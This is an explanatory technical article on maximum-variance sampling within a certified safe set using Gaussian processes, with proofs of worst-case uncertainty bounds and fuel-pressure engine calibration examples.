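# Sampling where a model is least certain within a safe set: learning a function everywhere, and why that is not safe optimisation

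## What is maximum-variance sampling, and what is a safe set?

Maximum-variance sampling is a rule for deciding where to measure an unknown function next. A statistical model fitted to the measurements so far predicts the function's value at every possible input and gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which measures its uncertainty. The experimenter takes the next measurement where the standard deviation is largest. If some inputs are dangerous, the experimenter applies the rule only within a safe set, the inputs that can be shown from the data so far to be safe with high probability. The method belongs to active learning, the part of machine learning about choosing which data to collect.

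The fuel supply of a petrol engine is a typical case. *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* (Zimmer, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes work at the engineering company Bosch on a high-pressure fuel system. With the engine under no load, the system has two inputs, engine speed and fuel pump actuation, and one output, the pressure in the fuel rail. Engineers want a model of how the pressure depends on the inputs because it speeds up engine calibration and saves on expensive prototypes. Test bench time is scarce, so each reading should be as informative as possible. The pressure must also stay within a limit, which was 18 MPa in a measurement run on a real car. The engineers don't know in advance which combinations of speed and pump actuation would exceed that limit, so they have to learn this from the same readings without exceeding it.

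### The Gaussian process

The usual model for this purpose is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. It treats the function's value at each input as a random variable, and any finite number of these variables have a joint Gaussian distribution. Broderick's (2026) tutorial takes this definition from the standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). Geostatisticians call the same technique kriging.

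The kernel k(x, x′) is the function that states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and so how smooth the unknown function is taken to be. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, use for their own engine example:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

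Here v is the variance of the function's value before any measurement, and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which the correlation fades. If engine speed is the only input and ℓ is 500 revolutions per minute (rpm), the pressures at two speeds 500 rpm apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at 1,000 rpm apart and to 0.01 at 1,500 rpm apart.

Each measurement y_i equals f(x_i) plus a random error with variance λ², the noise variance. After t measurements the model is again a Gaussian process, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give its mean and variance in closed form:

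μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

The vector k_t(x) holds the kernel values between x and each measured input, the matrix K_t holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, I is the identity matrix and y_t is the list of readings. The mean μ_t(x) is the prediction, a weighted sum of the readings. The variance σ_t²(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the measurements. Its square root σ_t(x), the predictive standard deviation, describes uncertainty about the function itself. A new reading at x would have the larger variance σ_t²(x) + λ².

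With a single measurement at x_1 and a prior variance of 1, the second formula simplifies to σ_1²(x) = 1 − k(x, x_1)² / (1 + λ²). If the noise variance λ² is 0.01 and the measurement is at 2,000 rpm, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.10 at 2,000 rpm and to 0.80 at 2,500 rpm. At 3,000 rpm, two lengthscales away, it falls only to 0.99.

These numbers depend heavily on the kernel. If the lengthscale were 1,000 rpm, the same reading would reduce the standard deviation at 2,500 rpm to 0.48 instead of 0.80. In practice, the lengthscale is usually estimated from the data. The standard approach, which Tebbe and colleagues describe, picks the values under which the observed data are most likely, but the estimate can be poor when there are few data points. A lengthscale that is too long makes the model understate the uncertainty at unmeasured inputs.

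### The rule

Write S_t for the permitted region after t measurements. Maximum-variance sampling then chooses

x_{t+1} = the input x in S_t with the greatest σ_t(x).

Suppose the engineers in the example may run the engine anywhere between 1,000 and 3,500 rpm. After the first reading at 2,000 rpm, the model is most uncertain at 3,500 rpm, the speed farthest away, so they take the next reading there. The following readings are at 1,000 rpm and then at 2,750 rpm, the middle of the widest gap between readings.

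Maximum-variance sampling has several other names. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) call it uncertainty sampling and describe it as one of the most popular active learning methods. Others call it maximum variance reduction or, when the measurements are noiseless, P-greedy.

The formula for σ_t²(x) uses the locations of the measurements but not the readings y_t, as Srinivas and colleagues point out. With a fixed kernel and a fixed region, an experimenter could therefore write down the whole measurement plan before switching the engine on. The plan above, for example, needed no pressure readings. The readings do matter if the experimenter re-estimates the lengthscale during the campaign, since σ_t(x) then depends on them through the kernel. They matter much more when the permitted region itself depends on them.

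### Constraint, seed and safe set

The objective f is the function that the experimenter wants to make large or, in a pure modelling task, to learn. The constraint s must stay at or above a threshold h for an input to be safe. In the fuel system, f is the pressure and one can set s(x) to 18 MPa minus the pressure at x, with h = 0, so the two functions differ only by a sign and a constant. They can also describe different quantities. In another application, Zimmer and colleagues modelled the hydrocarbons and oxygen in an engine's exhaust, and the engine's temperature had to stay below a limit. That takes one model for the emissions and another for the temperature, each with its own standard deviation. The model of s determines where measuring is allowed. Zimmer and colleagues then choose among the allowed inputs by the uncertainty of the model of f, since f is what they want to learn.

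The prediction for s alone cannot show that an input is safe, because it may be wrong. The standard remedy is a confidence interval, which runs from μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x) to μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x), with the multiplier β_t large enough for the true function to stay inside with high probability. (Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as the square root of β_t, so values of β_t from different papers are not directly comparable.) The safe set S_t contains every input at which the lower end of the interval for s reaches the threshold:

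S_t = all x with μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x) ≥ h, where μ_t and σ_t come from the model of s.

Suppose β_t is 2 and the model predicts a pressure of 15 MPa at two settings, which leaves a margin of 3 MPa at each. At the first setting the standard deviation is 1 MPa, so the lower bound on the margin is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 MPa and the setting enters the safe set. At the second setting the standard deviation is 2 MPa, so the lower bound is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 MPa and the setting stays out. The second setting may be safe, but the data do not yet establish that.

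Some authors phrase the test as a probability. Tebbe and colleagues define safe active learning as choosing the input with the greatest σ(x) among those whose probability of being unsafe, according to the model, is at most α. For a single input this is the same test, with a limit of 5% corresponding to a multiplier of 1.64 and a limit of 0.1% to a multiplier of 3.09. How strict α should be depends on how serious a violation would be. Zimmer and colleagues would demand near-certainty where the risk is a crash or an explosion, and less where the worst outcome is an unwanted shutdown.

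Limiting the chance of a violation at each input separately still allows violations to add up. A hundred readings, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe, produce five violations on average. Methods with formal guarantees therefore use a stricter condition. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a multiplier large enough for the confidence intervals to hold at all inputs and all steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ. This multiplier grows as the measurements accumulate information, and a larger multiplier makes the safe set smaller.

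Before the first measurement, this test cannot certify any input as safe. If the model of s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the threshold is 0, the lower bound is −β_t at every input, which is below the threshold. The method therefore needs a safe seed, which is one or more inputs already known to be safe from another source, such as the judgement of people who know the machine. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Zimmer and colleagues start with a few measurements in a small rectangle that experts are assumed to have declared safe. Each new reading of the safety indicator updates the model, and the certified area spreads outwards from the rectangle until it matches the truly safe area by iteration 24.

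*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still uses this construction, with several constraints. The lower bound for each constraint must clear its own threshold, and the initial safe set must not be empty. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds all earlier safe sets to the current one, so that the set never shrinks and always contains the seed. SafeOpt, an influential algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, also uses a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how fast the function can change with distance, to infer from one input that nearby inputs are safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular later versions do without this constant.

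The certified set S_t is easy to confuse with two others. One is the set of truly safe inputs, which nobody knows. It normally contains inputs that are not yet certified, and if the model is wrong, it can lack inputs that S_t includes. The other is the reachable safe set, which contains every input that can be certified by starting from the seed and measuring only certified inputs. An engine might be safe at low and high speeds but dangerous at a resonance in between. If the seed is at low speeds, the safe high speeds may never be certified, however many readings the engineers take. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), on tuning robots, accepts this limit and measures success against the best that any safe method could achieve from the same seed.

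### Where the method came from

Choosing data by their expected informativeness is older than its use with safety constraints. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) showed that the right criterion depends on what one wants to learn about, and derived criteria for three such goals. Hübotter and colleagues credit him as the first to consider a specific target region and to propose choosing measurements that reduce the uncertainty there. All three criteria assume that the true function lies within the range of functions the model allows, which MacKay thought "may prove to be their main weakness". This weakness matters more when the method also relies on the model to keep an engine intact.

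Seo, Wallat and colleagues (2000), in *Gaussian Process Regression*, brought the idea to Gaussian processes. They compared measuring where the predictive variance is high with measuring where a reading would most reduce the average variance over the inputs of interest, and found variance a reasonable criterion on a toy problem and a real benchmark. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, later added the safe set by combining a similar uncertainty criterion with a second model that separates safe from unsafe regions. Their intended applications included combustion engines and gas turbines.

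### Three goals

The safe set determines where an experimenter may measure, but not which point in it to measure next. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), existing methods of safe Bayesian optimisation (using such a model to search for the maximum of an expensive function) all define the safe set in the same way and differ in how they pick the next point inside it. That choice depends on which of three goals the experimenter has, and the same readings may serve one goal much better than another.

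An engineer who needs a calibration model wants to know the function accurately everywhere in a given set. The natural way to judge this accuracy is by the worst-case uncertainty, the largest σ_t(x) over the set. Maximum-variance sampling aims to reduce it by measuring the function where σ_t(x) is largest.

Enlarging the safe set is a different task. The goal is for S_t to fill more of the reachable safe set, so the useful readings are those that could raise the lower bound on s above the threshold at some input outside S_t. These readings are often near the edge of S_t. The most uncertain certified input may be there too, but it can just as well be in a corner where the pressure is low and the neighbouring settings are already certified. A reading there improves the model's accuracy without enlarging S_t.

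Optimisation has a different goal, which is to find a good input, such as the controller settings with which a robot performs best. The final choice is judged by simple regret, the gap between the best value and the value of the input that the experimenter recommends at the end. If poor settings also matter during the experiment, the measure is cumulative regret, which adds up the gaps at all the inputs measured. Optimisation doesn't require an accurate model of the whole set. If the confidence interval for f at one input has an upper limit of 3 and another input is already known to give at least 5, the first cannot be the best, but maximum-variance sampling will still measure it if σ_t(x) is greatest there. For this reason, Srinivas and colleagues judged the rule badly suited to optimising a function, though provably good for exploring it globally.

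*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* names the second and third goals as separate objectives of its algorithm, and recent evaluations use separate scores. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports the model's prediction error, the share of true values inside the nominal 95% intervals, the number of constraint violations and the volume of the certified set. A method that never left its seed would violate no constraints but certify nothing new.

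## Why does measuring the most uncertain point shrink the worst-case uncertainty?

A reading lowers the standard deviation σ at the measured input and at inputs nearby. The worst-case uncertainty is the largest σ in the whole region, so it stays high as long as any input is far from every reading. The standard proof uses information theory to show how quickly maximum-variance sampling lowers it. A reading taken where σ is large yields a lot of information about the function, but the total information that T readings can yield is limited, so the largest σ can't stay large for long.

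The proof assumes a fixed region, a kernel with k(x, x) at most 1, and the same noise variance λ² for every reading. Its first three steps come from Srinivas and colleagues. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) adds the fourth.

### The proof

**Step 1: the information in one reading.** Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is, and for a Gaussian variable with variance v it equals ½ log(2πe·v). Before a reading at x, the model predicts its value with variance σ²(x) + λ². Someone who already knew the function would still be unsure about the noise, which has variance λ². The difference between the two entropies is the information that the reading carries about the function:

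information from a reading at x = ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/λ²)

The information gained from a reading grows with σ(x), so if λ² is the same everywhere, the most uncertain input is also the most informative one. In the engine example, the lengthscale is 500 rpm, λ² = 0.01 and there is already one reading at 2,000 rpm. Using natural logarithms, a second reading at 2,000 rpm would yield 0.34 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), a reading at 2,500 rpm would yield 2.08 nats, and one at 3,500 rpm would yield 2.31 nats.

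**Step 2: the total.** The information from successive readings adds up, provided that each term uses the standard deviation left over from the earlier readings. If x_t is the input of reading t, the total after T readings is

½ Σ log(1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/λ²) = ½ log det(I + K_T/λ²)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and K_T is the kernel matrix from the variance formula. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value that this total can take for any choice of T inputs in the region. Whatever inputs the experimenter picks, the total is at most γ_T.

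**Step 3: from information to variance.** As a function of v, log(1 + v/λ²) is concave. It equals 0 at v = 0 and log(1 + 1/λ²) at v = 1, and between these points a concave function lies on or above the straight line that joins them. So for any variance v between 0 and 1,

v ≤ log(1 + v/λ²) / log(1 + 1/λ²)

All the variances lie in this range because k(x, x) is at most 1. Applying the inequality to each reading and adding up gives

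Σ σ²_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/λ²)

**Step 4: from the sum to the maximum.** Take any input x in the region. More data never raise the variance at x, so σ²_T(x) is at most σ²_{t−1}(x) for every earlier step t. At that step, the rule chose x_t because no input in the region had a greater variance, so σ²_{t−1}(x) is at most σ²_{t−1}(x_t). The final variance at x is therefore no greater than any of the T variances in the sum, and so no greater than their average:

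max σ²_T(x) ≤ 2γ_T / (T log(1 + 1/λ²))

The first three steps hold for any sequence of inputs. If an engineer took all T readings at 2,000 rpm, step 3 would still hold for the sum of the variances, but the standard deviation at 3,500 rpm would stay close to 1. Only step 4 uses the sampling rule. It also requires the region to stay fixed, because the model could have been more uncertain at an input that joined the region late than at the inputs measured before it joined.

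The bound is tighter when γ_T is small. This happens when the kernel makes the function's values strongly correlated, so a few measurements reveal most of what there is to learn and later ones add little.

### A worked case

The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′ describes functions of the form f(x) = wᵀx, with unknown weights w. Suppose there are two inputs, so that x is a point in the plane, and that x may lie anywhere within distance 1 of the origin. Let λ² be 0.01. The total information then depends on the two eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix, the sum of x_t x_tᵀ over all readings. These eigenvalues add up to at most T, and the information is greatest when both equal T/2. This gives

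γ_T ≤ log(1 + T/0.02)

For T = 100, γ_T is at most 8.52, and log(1 + 1/λ²) is 4.62. The bound on the worst-case variance is therefore 2 × 8.52 / (100 × 4.62) = 0.037, so the worst-case standard deviation is at most 0.19. For T = 400, γ_T is at most 9.90, and the bound on the standard deviation falls to 0.10.

The exact answer can also be worked out in this example. The rule alternates between two perpendicular directions at the edge of the disc, and after an even number of readings T, the greatest variance is 1/(1 + 50T). At T = 100, the true worst-case standard deviation is 0.014, about a fourteenth of the bound. Most of the slack comes from the averaging in step 4. The first two readings each have a variance of 1 and contribute 2.00 of the total of 2.09 over all 100 readings, so the average is far above the final maximum.

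Iwazaki and Takeno (2025), in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits*, tighten the bound by leaving such readings out of the average. A reading with σ greater than λ yields more than ½ log 2 = 0.35 nats, so there can be at most 3γ_T of them. If T is at least 6γ_T, at least half of the readings remain, and averaging over these gives

max σ_T(x) ≤ 4 √(λ² γ_T / T)

| Readings | Limit on γ_T | First bound on worst-case σ | Bound by Iwazaki and Takeno | Exact worst-case σ |
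|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.52 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 400 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

The new bound helps when the noise is small. With k(x, x) at most 1, it is tighter than the first bound only if λ² is below about 0.04, and its advantage grows as λ² falls further. Iwazaki and Takeno use the same argument to derive bounds for noiseless readings, where the first bound fails because γ_T becomes infinite.

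### How quickly the available information grows

Both bounds depend on the ratio γ_T/T, so they tend to zero whenever γ_T grows more slowly than T. The growth rate of γ_T depends on the kernel and on the number of input dimensions d. For the linear kernel, Srinivas and colleagues give a rate of order d log T.

The squared-exponential kernel describes functions that one can differentiate any number of times, which is often too smooth for a physical process. The Matérn kernels are a common alternative. They have a smoothness parameter ν, with small values for rough functions, and approach the squared-exponential kernel as ν tends to infinity. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, establish how γ_T grows for both kinds:

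- Matérn: (T/λ²)^(d/(2ν + d))
- squared-exponential: L^(d+1) / (log L)^d, where L is approximately log(T/λ²)

Their upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors, so nobody can improve these rates. (They define information without the factor ½, which does not affect the rates.)

Their argument uses a grid with about M points along each axis of the region, so the total number of points, about M^d, grows with the dimension d. The values on the grid determine the function up to a remainder, whose variance is of order M^(−2ν) for a Matérn kernel. Up to a constant, T noisy readings can then distinguish at most M^d + (T/λ²) M^(−2ν) independent features. A finer grid increases the first term and reduces the second. The two terms are equal when M is (T/λ²)^(1/(2ν + d)), and substituting this value gives the Matérn rate above.

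If γ_T grows at the Matérn rate, the bound on the worst-case standard deviation falls in proportion to T^(−ν/(2ν + d)). To halve it, the experimenter must multiply the number of readings by 2^(2 + d/ν):

| Input dimensions | Factor for ν = 2.5 | Factor for ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 64 | about 4 million |

Engineers can therefore learn an engine model with two inputs, but not one with ten inputs and a rough response unless they know more about its structure. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for optimisation algorithms whose guarantees depend on γ_T. These algorithms do better with smoother kernels and can do very badly when the function is rough and the dimension is high.

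For the squared-exponential kernel, the dimension appears only in the power of a logarithm. In the long run, halving the bound takes little more than four times as many readings in any dimension, but reaching that stage can take a very large number of readings. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the older and simpler rate (log T)^(d+1) exceeds T until T reaches about 5 × 10^17. The bound is of little use to the experimenter until γ_T is well below T.

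For Matérn kernels, Srinivas and colleagues had a bound in which the exponent of T was d(d + 1)/(2ν + d(d + 1)), or 0.86 for ν = 2.5 and five dimensions. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, lowered the exponent to d/(2ν + d), or 0.5 in the same case, apart from a logarithmic factor. At T = 10,000, this reduces the bound from about 2,700 to 100, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions all stay below a common limit. According to Janz and colleagues, whose own proof doesn't need this assumption, nobody has verified it for either the Matérn or the squared-exponential kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) had already improved the upper bound of order (log T)^(d+1)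 by a factor that grows like (log log T)^d.

### How good is choosing one point at a time?

Maximum-variance sampling picks the most informative next reading without looking further ahead. Choosing all T readings together might give a more informative set, but finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The greedy approach provably never gains far less information than the best set.

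The worst-case uncertainty shrinks because information has diminishing returns. In the engine example, a reading at 2,500 rpm yields 2.31 nats if it is the first, 2.08 nats after a reading at 2,000 rpm, and only 1.80 nats after readings at both 2,000 and 3,000 rpm. In general, if a set of readings A is part of a larger set B, a new reading adds at least as much information to A as to B. Mathematicians call a function of sets with this property submodular. Here the property follows from step 1, because the gain depends on the variance at the new input and more data can only lower that variance. Information is also monotonic, meaning that an extra reading never reduces the total.

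Suppose the best possible set of T readings yields F* nats of information, and the greedy choice has reached F nats so far. Adding the best set to the current readings would bring the total to at least F*. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those T readings on its own to the current ones sum to at least F* − F. At least one of them therefore gains (F* − F)/T or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step thus removes at least 1/T of the remaining gap to F*. After T steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/T)^T F*, which is less than F*/e, so the greedy readings yield at least (1 − 1/e) F*, or about 63% of the best possible information.

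The rule is guaranteed at least 63% of the maximum information, and it can do better. In the linear example above, it attains the full maximum for every even T. However, 63% of the information about the function as a whole does not mean a worst-case standard deviation within 63% of the best achievable.

Srinivas and colleagues also use the inequality in the other direction. They run the greedy rule on a computer and calculate the information it gains. Since γ_T is at most 1.58 times that amount, this gives a numerical upper limit on γ_T for a particular kernel and region, with no unknown constants. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) uses the same two properties to correct models that combine several Gaussian processes and overstate their variance.

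### Planning every reading in advance

The rule can be run on a computer because σ_t does not depend on the values of the readings, which is a property of the Gaussian distribution. When several variables are jointly Gaussian, learning the value of one shifts the expected values of the others by an amount that depends on that value. It also narrows their distributions, but by an amount that depends only on the correlations and the noise variance. Pressure readings of 12 MPa and 16 MPa at the same engine speed give different predictions with the same standard deviations.

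The engineers can therefore work out both the plan and its final accuracy before they book the test bench. They simulate the rule one reading at a time until the greatest σ_t(x) falls below their target. In the linear example, a target of 0.01 takes 200 readings. They can also take the planned readings in any order, or divide them among several test benches, because the final standard deviations do not depend on the order.

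The same property means that σ_t(x) does not respond to evidence that the model is wrong. If a reading is ten standard deviations from the prediction, the kernel or the noise variance is probably wrong, yet σ_t(x) is the same as it would have been after an unsurprising reading, because the formula assumes the model is correct. If engineers respond by re-estimating the lengthscale, the proof above no longer applies, since it requires the same kernel throughout.

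### From uncertainty to error

So far, the proof concerns σ_T, a quantity inside the model, but the engineers care about the actual error |f(x) − μ_T(x)|, where f is the real pressure curve. One way to connect the two is to assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Then σ²_T(x) is the average squared error at x, as *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) explains. But the engine's pressure curve is a single fixed function, and it's hard to say what calling it a random draw would mean.

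The alternative is to assume only that f is not too complex, as measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. This space contains the weighted sums of k(·, x_1), k(·, x_2) and so on, along with the limits of such sums. For the linear kernel, the norm of f(x) = wᵀx is the length of w. For a Matérn kernel, the norm is comparable to a combined measure of the size of the function and its derivatives up to order ν + d/2, so functions that wiggle a lot have a large norm.

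Write z_1, …, z_T for the weights that the prediction μ_T(x) gives to the readings. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues prove that

σ²_T(x) = max (f(x) − Σ z_t f(x_t))² + λ² Σ z_t²

where the maximum is over all functions f of norm at most 1. The first term is the worst squared error that the prediction could make if the readings had no noise. It is there because the readings leave the function's shape partly open. The second term is the variance that noise in the readings passes on to the prediction. Without noise only the first term remains, and the standard deviation is then exactly the worst error over functions of norm 1. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) notes that researchers on interpolation have long studied this quantity under the name of power function.

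The engine example with one reading at 2,000 rpm shows both terms. To predict the value at 2,500 rpm, the model gives the reading a weight of 0.60. The worst squared error over functions of norm 1 is 0.632 and the noise term is 0.004, so the variance is 0.636. At 2,000 rpm, the weight is 0.99, the worst squared error is 0.0001 and the noise term is 0.0098. A large standard deviation therefore comes mostly from a lack of nearby readings, and noise accounts for most of the small standard deviation that remains next to a reading.

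If the norm of f is at most B instead of 1, the error due to the function's shape is at most B σ_T(x). The error due to noise is random. Suppose that the noise in the readings is independent, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then the noise error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R σ_T(x)/λ. Adding the two errors gives an upper limit

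f(x) ≤ μ_T(x) + (B + (R/λ) √(2 log(1/δ))) σ_T(x)

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and a corresponding lower limit. For B = 2, R = λ and 95% confidence over both sides, the multiplier of σ_T(x) is 4.7, compared with the familiar 1.96 for a Gaussian variable. In the linear example with 100 readings, the bound of 0.19 on the standard deviation guarantees an error of at most 0.91 at any one chosen input. With the exact value of 0.014 this becomes 0.07, for a function whose values lie between −2 and 2.

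The bound depends on B, a limit on the function's norm that the engineers must know or assume, and the readings alone can't confirm it. If the true norm is twice B, the interval can be too narrow wherever the engineers choose to measure.

The interval also applies to only one input at a time. To cover 1,000 inputs together with 95% confidence, the engineers must divide the permitted failure probability among the inputs, which raises the multiplier from 4.7 to 6.6. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues use a fine grid to extend the guarantee to a continuous region. This adds further logarithmic terms, and they derive their guarantee on simple regret from the extended version.

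There is a further condition, which maximum-variance sampling on a fixed region meets automatically: the choice of inputs must not depend on the noise. Because σ_t ignores the readings, the noise cannot influence where the next one goes. Many other methods choose inputs in the light of earlier readings, and then noise that happens to be high in one place can steer the whole sequence. The usual intervals for such methods contain γ_T. One appears in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026), with the multiplier

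√(B² + (2R²/λ²)(γ_T + log(1/δ)))

for all inputs in the region together. With B = 2, R = λ, 95% confidence and γ_T = 8.5, as in the linear example, this is 5.2, which is actually smaller than the 6.6 above. With γ_T = 100, which a rough kernel in several dimensions can easily reach, it is 14.5. In 2021, Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues left open whether one could remove γ_T from intervals for inputs that depend on the noise. Janz and colleagues report that a result by Lattimore from 2023 has since ruled this out in general.

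Both kinds of interval are wider than necessary because they multiply B by the full σ_T(x), including its noise term. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) multiplies B by the square root of the first term alone, then adds a separate limit for the noise. In the engine example with one reading, B = 2 and R = λ, this reduces the half-width of the interval at 2,500 rpm from 3.8 to 1.8, at the same confidence for a single input. The paper's published intervals are somewhat wider because they hold for all inputs and all steps at once. They also cover noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, including noise for which only a limit on the variance is known.

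### When some readings are noisier than others

Everything above assumes the same noise variance at every input, but the noise in real sensors often varies. A pressure reading, for example, may fluctuate more at high engine speeds. If the noise variance at x is λ²(x), a reading there gives ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/λ²(x)) nats of information, so the most informative input is the one with the largest σ²(x)/λ²(x).

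Suppose the function's values at two inputs are uncorrelated. At the first, the variance σ² is 1 and the noise variance is also 1, so a reading yields 0.35 nats of information. At the second, σ² is only 0.25 but the noise variance is 0.01, so a reading yields 1.63 nats. Maximum-variance sampling chooses the first input, where it would take 25 readings to gain as much information as one reading at the second. The 63% guarantee requires choosing the most informative input each time, so it no longer applies to this rule.

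Which input is better to measure first depends on what the engineers want. A reading at the second input gives more information about the function, but it leaves the worst-case variance at 1. A reading at the first input halves the variance there to 0.5. To reduce the worst-case uncertainty, the engineers must eventually measure the noisy input, however little information each reading gives.

The rule still shrinks the worst-case uncertainty. Step 4 of the proof uses only the fact that the rule chooses the greatest variance, and the earlier steps still hold with each input's own noise variance substituted. If the noise variance always lies between λ²_min and λ²_max, the bound becomes 2γ_T / (T log(1 + 1/λ²_max)), with γ_T computed as though every reading had noise variance λ²_min. When the two limits are far apart, the bound is much weaker.

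Iwazaki and Takeno study a related case in which the noise variance changes between readings but is the same for every input available at a given step, as on a test bench that vibrates more in the afternoon. The most uncertain input is still the most informative at each step, and their bound replaces λ² with the average noise variance over the T readings.

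## How do the chosen points cover a region?

A reading lowers the uncertainty mostly at nearby inputs, so maximum-variance sampling spreads its readings out, and it visits the edges of the region early.

### Five readings on an interval

Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1, the kernel is squared-exponential with a prior variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 0.2, and λ² is 0.01. Before any reading, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere, so the first location is arbitrary. Here the experimenter starts at 0.5.

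| Reading | Input | Greatest σ afterwards | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.245 | 0.12 |

The ends are 2.5 lengthscales from the middle, so the first reading barely reduces the uncertainty there, and the next two readings are at the ends. The centres of the two remaining gaps are then tied for the greatest standard deviation. After the reading at 0.25, the standard deviation is greatest at 0.76 rather than 0.75, because the new reading also slightly reduces the uncertainty on the near side of the other gap.

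The worst-case uncertainty barely changes over the first four readings, then drops by two thirds at the fifth, which is taken in the last wide gap. An experimenter who stopped after the fourth reading would see almost no improvement in this measure, even though the function would already be well known over half of the interval.

### Gaps and spacing

Researchers who study interpolation use two distances to describe how points cover a region. The fill distance h is the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest reading, which is the radius of the largest hole. The separation distance q is the smallest distance between two readings. For the five readings above, h is 0.13, reached midway between 0.5 and 0.76, and q is 0.24, the distance between 0.76 and 1.

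A small h keeps the error low everywhere. A large q prevents near-duplicate readings, which add little information and make the kernel matrix hard to invert accurately.

Geometry limits both distances. Balls of radius h around the n readings cover the region, so in d dimensions h is at least a constant times n^(−1/d). Balls of radius q/2 around the readings do not overlap, so q is at most another constant times n^(−1/d). The readings are evenly spread in the long run if h never exceeds some fixed multiple of q.

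### Guarantees without noise

When the readings have no noise, the greatest σ is exactly the worst error over functions of norm 1, and the rule is called P-greedy. De Marchi and colleagues introduced it in 2005, but proved only that this error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d). Evenly spread points do much better than that for smooth kernels. Santin and Haasdonk (2018) proved in *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* that P-greedy also achieves these faster rates. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the worst error is at most a constant times n^(−ν/d). For infinitely smooth kernels such as the squared-exponential, it is at most a constant times exp(−c·n^(1/d)), for some positive c. These are the best rates known for any way of placing the points.

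The proof represents each input x by the function k(·, x). Without noise, σ(x) is the distance from this function to the nearest weighted sum of the measured inputs' functions. P-greedy therefore always adds the function that the current collection approximates worst. By a general theorem on greedy approximation, if some n-dimensional spaces, however chosen, can approximate all the functions with an error that falls like n^(−α), then the greedy error also falls like n^(−α). Evenly spread points provide such spaces, so P-greedy achieves the same rate as they do.

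With ν = 2 and two inputs, the constant in the bound for P-greedy is 64 times the constant for evenly spread points. The theorem guarantees how fast the error falls, but gives little information about how large it is after 20 readings.

The bound shrinks much more slowly when readings are noisy. With ν = 2.5 and two inputs, halving the noise-free bound takes 1.7 times as many readings, compared with 7.0 times for the noisy bound in the previous section.

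Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk (2019), in *A novel class of stabilized greedy kernel approximation algorithms*, proved that no placement can beat the Matérn rate, even if someone optimises all n points together. Any n points leave a hole whose radius h is at least of order n^(−1/d). A smooth bump can fit inside this hole, equal to 1 at the centre and 0 at every reading. The readings match those of the zero function, so the model predicts 0 and the error at the centre is 1. A narrow bump has a large norm, of order h^(−ν), so scaling it down to norm 1 leaves an error of order h^ν. The worst error is therefore at least of order n^(−ν/d).

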